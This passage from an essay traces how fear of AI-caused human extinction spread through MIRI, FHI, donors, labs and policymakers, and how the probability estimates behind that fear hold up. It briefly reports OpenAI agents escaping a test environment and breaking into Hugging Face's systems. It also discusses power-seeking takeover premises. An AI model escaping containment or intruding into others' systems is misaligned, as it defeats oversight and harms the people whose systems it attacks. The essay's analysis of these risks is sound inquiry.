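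Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest donor that MIRI names. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts its total at $15.9 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $3.4 million, and Jaan Tallinn $1.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation and two anonymous Ethereum investors among donors of at least $500,000. One of these investors gave about $15.6 million in 2021, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy has given in total.

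Open Philanthropy's large grants to MIRI came after Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million over two. Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI had been warning about AI for more than a decade before these grants, so they cannot have caused its belief. They do show how close the people involved were. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, may have judged MIRI fairly, but he was not an outsider. He was the former FHI researcher who had shared a house with Karnofsky.

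MIRI's income varies widely from year to year. According to Intellispect, a site that presents American charities' tax filings, MIRI took in $25.6 million and spent $6.8 million in 2021, when Buterin and one of the anonymous investors gave. For 2022, Intellispect shows income of $1.9 million and spending of $5.3 million. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists income of $1.53 million and spending of $6.51 million for 2024, the year in which MIRI formally put campaigning ahead of research. MIRI could afford the 2024 shortfall because it still had $16.5 million in assets.

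METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, took in $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is almost nine times MIRI's income. If donors mainly wanted to fund the most frightening message, they would have given the money to MIRI. One year proves little when gifts are so irregular, but the figures do not suggest that alarm is an easy way to raise funds.

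FHI was part of Oxford and filed no tax return of its own, so its income is harder to trace. Its backers, including James Martin, the European Union and Elon Musk, had different aims.

Thiel's support is hard to reconcile with the view that donors dictated what the institutes said. He seemed to favour faster innovation, yet the Singularity Institute became more pessimistic while he was supporting it. He is not among MIRI's large donors of the past five years. According to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's essay on the rationalists, he now places advocates of AI safety, including Yudkowsky, in the legion of the Antichrist. Yudkowsky did not change his message to keep Thiel, though losing him mattered less once a richer supporter had arrived.

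### From the institutes into companies and government

The institutes helped create the companies whose work they fear. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and he became an early investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Washington Post* report, describes the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic as researchers with links to the AI safety movement. *What just happened?*, an insider's essay, argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI over the last decade, and that their work helped the three leading companies "push hard on the path to AGI under the banner of safety".

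In a 2024 paper in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how this network sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", one whose members share moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, follow career advice there, and later write research that draws in other students. This is a good way to study how a newcomer becomes a member, but it cannot show what she would have believed without the forum. That would require a comparison with similar people who never found it.

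The network has had plenty of money for recruiting. La Nación reports that a group of wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on university gifts, nonprofits, grants and fellowships. According to the newspaper, this spending sent talented people into companies and politics. One organisation that trains newcomers received more than $15 million in a single year from the field's largest philanthropy.

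Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Schumer had asked to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told its reporter that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. This is probably the strongest evidence for the charge that organisations promote the fear, because a senator's staff help to decide which experts the senator hears. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had compared these offices' proposals with those of similar offices without such staff.

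Campaigners also approach politicians directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes how the group ControlAI advertises to the public and sends unsolicited emails to lawmakers. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding rules on superintelligence. These are the campaign's own figures, and politicians who accept a briefing on human extinction are unlikely to be typical. Still, few of the 112 can have planned to take up the subject before someone wrote to them.

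### Hubinger and Coxon

Evan Hubinger has worked in two parts of this network, first at MIRI and later at Anthropic. In the summer of 2022, when he was three years out of university and working at MIRI, he gave a talk to AI safety fellows in Berkeley. He told them he guessed that an AI which believed it could kill us would simply do so. La Nación reports that the talk attracted little attention. By September 2026 he was leading Anthropic's alignment science team, and when he said something similar on X, tens of millions of people saw it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%.

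Anthropic gave Hubinger an audience, but his fear did not begin there, because he gave the same warning when he had no product to sell. He may have become afraid while working at MIRI, or he may have gone to work there because he was already worried.

Hubinger was replying to Coxon's resignation post. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives Coxon's history. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and spent time among rationalists in London. So both institutes had some part in forming his opinions, FHI through the book and MIRI through the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. But in 2023 he went to OpenAI to work on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. A friend told him this work could endanger the world, and he carried on. A former colleague remembered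 him as a "normal researcher". He says he grew more worried as the models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accuses effective altruists of planning the whole affair. Coxon's account on X was less than a week old and had no followers. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts shared his post within 15 minutes. One belonged to a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes scenarios of AI catastrophe. Twenty-seven members of Congress later shared the post.

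Somebody must have arranged the interview in advance, so the publicity was planned. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The timing fits his version and the accusation equally well. Much of the rest of the article is about who had an account on an effective altruist forum, who used to date whom, and who worked where. One of the researchers it names had been at FHI. These ties show that the people know one another, but not that any of them told Coxon what to think. Thiel co-founded *The Stanford Review* in 1987, but that is another such tie and does not refute the accusation.

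The accusation also doesn't fully account for the events of that summer. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Effective altruists wrote reports about the attack and campaigned on it, but they didn't cause it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his view the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's advances in mathematics had dried the ground before Coxon struck his match. The writer Jasmine Sun, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, adds that the public was already angry about data centres. She recalls that people in AI safety had argued among themselves about whether to approach populists such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson at all, which suggests that they weren't all following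 one plan.

Within about 48 hours, Fortune (2026) reports, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister wanted a treaty on superintelligence. MIRI's earlier work played some part in this reaction. Mowshowitz says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had already persuaded one congressman, Greg Casar. But the organisations had been warning people for more than twenty years without getting a similar response, so their efforts alone cannot explain it.

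Duncan's more useful complaint is about the people who are supposed to check such claims. In Huxiu's translation, he estimates that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no conflict-of-interest rules. He accepts that Coxon may be sincere. He wants mandatory declarations of interest and outside teams to repeat the evaluations, which would both be sensible whether or not AI is deadly.

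### The argument that doom advertises the product

Another group of critics blames the industry more than the institutes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The science writer Philip Ball argues more carefully in Prospect that the industry has set the terms of the debate by exploiting old stories about rebellious machines and the myth of engineers too clever for anyone else to question. He says that people who promise AI will solve everything and people who predict it will kill everyone both proclaim its power, and that broadcasters treat both as experts while ignoring the critics or bringing them on as token sceptics.

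Adam Becker made a similar argument in his *Atlantic* review of MIRI's book. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes him as saying that those who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who promise salvation. His argument doesn't require them to be lying, since someone may sincerely oppose superintelligence and still persuade investors that it is coming. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher in *The AI Con*. They accept that some signers of warnings are sincere, but accuse others of running a con to attract investment or grants, and they name Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, as one who wants grants.

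Russell Johnson, the scholar of religion who wrote the Religion News Service article, cites an Amazon Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the company's Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways. Amazon evidently expected the commercial to make viewers want the product. This shows that a company can use a joke about murder to sell a product, but it is weaker evidence about a researcher who says that his employer's work may really kill people.

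Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how companies sell AGI to investors. Ordinary hype fails when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" can keep investors interested for years because it promises a transformation too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Investors who say they are safeguarding humanity's future can also present a risky bet as a duty. This explanation is plausible for companies that promise AGI, and their promises are vague. But the paper is a theoretical reading of statements by the industry's leaders, so it can't show that talk of extinction led any investor to pay more.

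The argument doesn't explain where the fear came from, because the fear came first. Yudkowsky wrote his chapter on AI risk in 2006, four years before DeepMind was founded and fifteen before Anthropic. The Singularity Institute had nothing to advertise except itself. Bender and Hanna's suspicion of Bourgon also fits badly with the tax filings, which show that MIRI spent more than four times what it took in during 2024, when Bourgon was in charge.

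The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. A firm that wants to impress customers with its power would normally add that it has that power under control, but Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Zvi Mowshowitz says that the laboratories discourage current employees from discussing the subject, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried feel they must resign before they can speak. He is a partisan, but the resignations are public. According to Huxiu, Coxon left two months before his shares had fully vested. He evidently kept some, because Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity.

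Other parts of the industry are spending money to dispel the fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has started a political fund and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for the petrol bomb at Altman's home. He had slightly more evidence than Abrams did, since an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about MIRI's book. Sacks and Lehane clearly don't see talk of extinction as good publicity for AI.

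A critic can still reply that companies in the industry have different interests. Fear might harm a chip seller but help a company that expects to cope well with strict regulation, and some of Coxon's opponents think favourable regulation was the aim. Anthropic's share sale also went ahead in November despite the warnings, so the damage to the company may have been small, even if nobody there intended the warning as an advertisement.

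Johnson suggests another way the fear helps the industry, and it fits the history better. People who think AGI is dangerous and inevitable may conclude that they should build it before somebody less careful does. Such a belief can be sincere and still help the industry more than any advertisement, because it leads people to found AI companies.

The sceptic wennerberg (2026) believes that the researchers who warn of an AI apocalypse are sincere but express their fears badly. In his view, Hubinger mentioned the possible death of everyone as if it were a fun fact. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* describes how wennerberg asked Marx at a book talk why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction had so little to do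 with each other, and the audience laughed.

### Scientists who worried before the institutes, or outside them

The institutes were not the source of the fear, because people had it before 2000. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Wiener had stated much of the misalignment problem forty years before the Singularity Institute opened.

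Turing and Wiener both drew on the stories that Ball describes. Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Samuel Butler wrote about machines overtaking people, and Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. I. J. Good had worked with Turing during the war, so these early warnings are not entirely independent of one another. Ball is right that writers imagined the danger first. But Turing also supported his warning by arguing that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and readers can judge that argument without having read *Erewhon*.

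The best-known evidence that scientists now share the worry is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories called on the world to give preventing extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025) reproduces the sentence. More than 350 people signed within days, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list does not show where the signatories got their opinion, because an organisation can collect signatures without having persuaded anybody. The statement also gives no probability, so someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as readily as Yudkowsky could.

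Stuart Russell came to the fear partly through the institutes. The third edition of the AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in 2009, cites Yudkowsky's chapter from Bostrom's book, and he gave the keynote at FHI's conference in 2013. But he also likes to quote Wiener's warning, and he had spent decades designing systems that pursue whatever objective they are given. He had good reason to see the difficulty himself, though by the time he became prominent on the subject he had read the people who saw it before him.

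Hinton looks more independent. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and he said then that he had once thought machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away or more. He no longer thought so after seeing what language models could do. *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller nine years earlier, so he had surely come across the argument, but work in his own field changed his estimate of how soon it would matter. Bengio also became publicly alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. Neither man needed a grant from the network, and Hinton gave up a well-paid post. According to Prospect, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

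Paul Christiano's warning is weaker as independent evidence, because he has belonged to the network for years and once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His change of mind is still informative. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, although he had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely.

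Seth Lazar, the philosopher who found the TESCREAL account too polemical, used to argue that the field should attend to more immediate harms, and that it might never build a system able to damage civilisation by itself. He told the *Washington Post*'s reporter that reasoning models and then working agents had made him less confident of this. He now thinks that rogue agents could cause havoc within a year or two, but he still finds extinction too large a leap. This looks more like a response to events than a conversion, since he accepted only as much of the warning as he thought they supported.

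### What the organisations explain

The organisations explain more of the fear inside the laboratories than elsewhere, because they supplied the laboratories' vocabulary, some of their early money and many of their staff. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said in reply to Coxon that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may know more than junior staff, and may also have joined when hardly anyone applied to a safety-minded AI company unless they already worried about AI. A company could distinguish between these explanations by comparing people of equal rank who joined before and after ChatGPT made the field fashionable.

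Even there, not every protest comes from the institutes' beliefs. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson is not very worried about extinction.

The organisations explain less of the fear among scientists such as Hinton, and still less of the public's. Polling figures from David Shor, a Democratic pollster, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggest that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The same voters rank AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Campaigners probably helped to spread the idea, but a public gripped by a doomsday movement would be unlikely to rank AI so low.

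Talking Points Memo's writer finds the ideas of rationalists and effective altruists largely absurd, and their prominence among those who expect extinction makes him hesitate to accept the warning. He adds that this doesn't show AI is fine. His skepticism is reasonable, but how much is warranted depends on facts that neither side seems to have collected. Historians would need to know when each prominent signatory first encountered the takeover argument, who presented it, and what the signatory had previously written about AI. They would also need to follow applicants for the network's fellowships, comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If both groups became equally worried over the next few years, the money mostly went to people who would have come to believe the argument anyway, but if only the fellows did, the fellowships caused their belief.

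## 2012 to 2026: Tests for telling risk analysis from apocalyptic belief

Until somebody does that research, an outsider has to judge the warning by other signs. Critics look at how the believers behave, whether earlier predictions came true, and what the stated probabilities are based on. A test of this kind helps only if true warnings pass it more often than false ones. Suppose 2 of every 100 warnings of an unprecedented disaster are true. Someone who rejects all 100 will be right 98 times but miss both real disasters.

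### Arguments about the claim and arguments about its believers

In *Superintelligence*, a talk he gave at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski describes two ways to judge a persuasive argument for something strange. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will reach Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Someone who takes the inside view asks how they know and weighs their answers. Someone who takes the outside view looks at their robes, their remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and decides that they belong to a cult, even if she can't refute their arguments.

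Cegłowski had learned to distrust his own judgement. As a young man he listened to late-night conspiracy programmes on the radio and sometimes pulled over on the way home, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cites Scott Alexander, who read a series of crank histories of the world and was convinced by each one, and then by each rebuttal. Alexander learned from this that feeling convinced was a poor guide to the truth. But a reader this easily persuaded should be equally wary of a witty talk against superintelligence.

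Most of Cegłowski's arguments from the inside view are jokes with a serious point. He argues that greater intelligence does not always win, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into its carrier and the Australian army failed to exterminate the emus in the 1930s. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats intelligence as unlimited power, though people have wiped out many other species without needing their cooperation. He also doubts that a complex mind would have a goal as simple as making paperclips, but he supports this mainly with a robot from a cartoon. Finally, he says that engineers cannot even build a secure webcam, so they will never write flawless ethics into a machine that gives them only one chance. That counts against the Singularity Institute's remedy, as Karnofsky had argued, but it also makes the danger look worse.

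Cegłowski's arguments from the outside view are the ones people still repeat. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes him calling the belief "Religion 2.0" and describing AI risk as string theory for programmers, "completely inaccessible to experiment". Boing Boing (2016) quotes his complaint that if trillions of future lives are at stake, a believer cannot rationally work on malaria, war or global warming. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addresses both kinds of argument.

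The outside view applies to sceptics as well. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptics by their type of "mistaken thinking" and hope to reveal their motives, although they also say that nobody can fairly accuse a given sceptic of a hidden agenda. This argument about disbelievers has the same weakness as Cegłowski's remarks about believers. An outsider can give less weight to both groups' testimony, but it would be the genetic fallacy to conclude that this refutes their claims.

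### Dated predictions

Cegłowski's UFO visitors gave a date, as have many people predicting AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked dates given for AI in *How We're Predicting AI*. Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, whose researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Ninety-five of these gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

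Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea, which Hughes had taken from Kevin Kelly, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that window by chance, so the result hardly supports the idea. A looser version is still possible, because someone who expects AI twenty years before her death also expects to be rescued.

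The 95 predictions gave more support to the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Thirty-four of them put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date that close makes the predictor's work seem important, but it is far enough off that few people will hold her to it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. They had apparently read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong sorted the data again. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for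 other AI researchers. This may be because AGI researchers know more about the subject, or because optimists choose to work on AGI.

This episode reflects well on the two institutes. Their staff published evidence that nobody, including their own colleagues, could predict when AI would arrive, and they put the data online, where Grace could find the error.

People on every side have missed dates. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan aimed at a singularity by 2010. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also describe Kurzweil's long-standing critic Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72%, though he warned that the figure was only notional. In the United States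 it has since passed 90%. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also examined well-known sceptics, including the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

Some cautious forecasters did well. MIRI points to a survey published in 1973 in which the most common estimate was that AI at the level of an adult human was more than fifty years away.

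A missed date does not show that AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded, more modestly, that everyone should be much less certain about when it will arrive, allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes progress stage by stage, so readers can check its early stages against events. But even if its forecasts about programming came true, they would not confirm the ending in which machines kill everybody.

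### The record of earlier apocalypses

An outsider could also ask how often predictions of doom come true. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, traces the history of the fear that technology will destroy civilisation. It finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, he hoped that air power would convince kings that war was folly. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice.

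The fear became popular after the First World War, when commentators across the West expected ever stronger weapons to destroy civilisation. Later fears concerned nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. The writer concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply and, like Hughes, separates these fears from Christian millenarianism.

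Civilisation has survived all of these so far, but not all of the people who worried were wrong. In the 1920s some people feared another great war, and it came, with worse weapons. Some of them foresaw the bombing of cities but overestimated how much damage it would do to civilisation. Nobody knows what a full nuclear war would do, because there has never been one.

A simple count is also less reassuring than it looks. Laplace's rule of succession is a rough formula for the chance of something that has not happened in $n$ comparable trials:

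$$P = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, five failed predictions of apocalypse leave a one in seven chance, or about 14%, that the next will come true. A sceptic needs 99 failures to bring the figure below 1%. She can find that many by counting religious prophecies too, but then her answer depends on whether a prediction based on scripture is comparable with one based on engineering.

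Defenders also reply that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors will always find that past predictions of it were wrong, however dangerous the world has been. This argument works only for extinction. Many of Palladium's cases were predictions of famine or collapse, which plenty of people would have survived to record.

Survival is still some evidence, despite this reply. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad in which every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen never meant to hit him. Similarly, a species that has outlived many predictions of its extinction may suspect that the danger was smaller than people said, though philosophers disagree about how much it can infer. The Palladium writer accepts that each prediction has its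 own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend.

### Where the probabilities come from

In 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined that reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that researchers and companies may find such forecasts useful, but object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, everyone would ask for the evidence. They know of three ways to provide such evidence.

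Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For more unusual events, the choice of class is subjective. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

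Deduction requires a model that people can trust. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human brain does and assume that a machine needs about as much, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of the machine.

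That leaves personal judgement, which would deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show who is good at judging rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart if they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, it would take roughly a hundred thousand, which is still more than anyone makes.

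Narayanan and Kapoor also think the errors mostly push estimates upwards. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to discuss reasons for underestimation in the same detail, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude more than this argument supports. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, an earlier home of the newsletter, asked whether uncertainty undermines low estimates of risk as well as high ones. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one of 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor have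 better support for their recommendation that governments prefer policies that would be worthwhile under a wide range of estimates.

Another reader asked what the probabilities measure. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to divert it, and climate scientists can describe a future in which nobody cuts emissions. AI has no comparable baseline, because it would not exist without human action, and companies that want to sell it already try to make it do what they intend. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore be assuming very different amounts of effort on safety.

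### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to explain the reasoning behind an estimate of AI risk is a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He divided the risk into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation. In the two right-hand columns, only the probabilities of the third and fifth premises are changed, by 20 percentage points each.

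| Premise | Carlsmith | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 20% | 60% |
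| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.3% | 11.6% |

The highest result is nine times the lowest, although the three forecasters agree on four of the premises and differ only moderately on the others. Carlsmith himself had revised his estimate to more than 10% by the following year. This confirms much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about such numbers. Unlike a bare p(doom), however, the table shows two people which premises they disagree about.

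Sceptics often say that a scenario with so many conditions can fail at any of them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful. Their reply does not answer the objection, since present harms do not make any of the conditions for extinction more likely to hold. A better answer is that Carlsmith's method already allows for failure at every condition, and the probabilities still multiply to about 5%.

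In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects to averaging when the premises are this uncertain, because a few very high possibilities can pull the average far above the typical result. Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at 1.6% and thinks it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. But the average is the right figure for some decisions. Suppose a passenger does not know whether her aeroplane belongs to a fleet in which one flight in a thousand crashes or one in which one flight in ten does. If both are equally likely, her chance of crashing is about 5%, which already accounts for the possibility that she is in the safer fleet. Bates's approach does show how much she would gain by finding out which fleet it is before she boards.

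### Asking many people

A group's judgement might be more reliable than one person's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting events such as elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. The AI specialists' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

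Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. The gap between the specialists and the superforecasters should have narrowed if the specialists had strong evidence that the superforecasters lacked, or if the superforecasters could have shown the specialists where they went wrong. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

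Selection affects both groups. Specialists in AI risk usually chose the subject because it worried them. Superforecasters may include an unusual number of effective altruists, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, and in that case even their estimate of 0.38% could be too high. But they earned their reputation on questions where nothing dramatic usually happens, and the habit of expecting this could make them underestimate the chance of a real break with the past.

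AI Impacts, which published Grace's correction, ran a much larger survey in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Most of those invited did not reply. Respondents who considered all the ways advances in AI might cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, gave a median probability of 5%. The median was 10% among others, who considered only cases in which people could not control the AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely, so the figures are very rough. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys.

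Older surveys had worse problems. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used polls of experts to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. According to Fisher and Severini, only 31% of the people he and a colleague contacted replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Armstrong's corrected figures suggest how much this could matter, since the AGI researchers in his data were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away.

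With eight billion people alive, a risk of 0.38% means 30 million deaths on average, and a risk of 3% means 240 million. Someone who trusts either median has reason to spend money on prevention. Which median they trust matters more when deciding whether to support a worldwide halt, which would have large costs and dangers of its own.

### What people already believe about technology

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, examine the differences in worldview that divided the tournament. They separate "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Among transformationalists, Vinge thought the singularity inevitable, while Bostrom thinks superintelligence only likely. Among sceptics, Modis makes long-range forecasts of his own, while the philosopher Margaret Boden thought such forecasts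 could not be meaningful.

In their view, the camps disagree about three questions that science cannot settle: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far back in history people should look when making predictions, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has described himself as mildly depressed.

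The question about innovation is whether new ideas appear faster than new obstacles. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, society has to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. Sceptics take this as a sign of coming stagnation. A transformationalist can answer that machines able to do research would increase the effort much faster than that. The two sides accept the same figure but disagree about what AI will be able to do.

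Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. This is fair to Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns runs from the Big Bang to the 2040s. The takeover argument assumes less. It requires only that machines surpass people at some point, even if progress does not stay exponential, and it concerns what a machine does, whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent. A sceptic who says no such machine will arrive this century is also making a long-range prediction and has to defend it. Boden avoids that burden by refusing to forecast, but without a forecast she cannot promise safety either.

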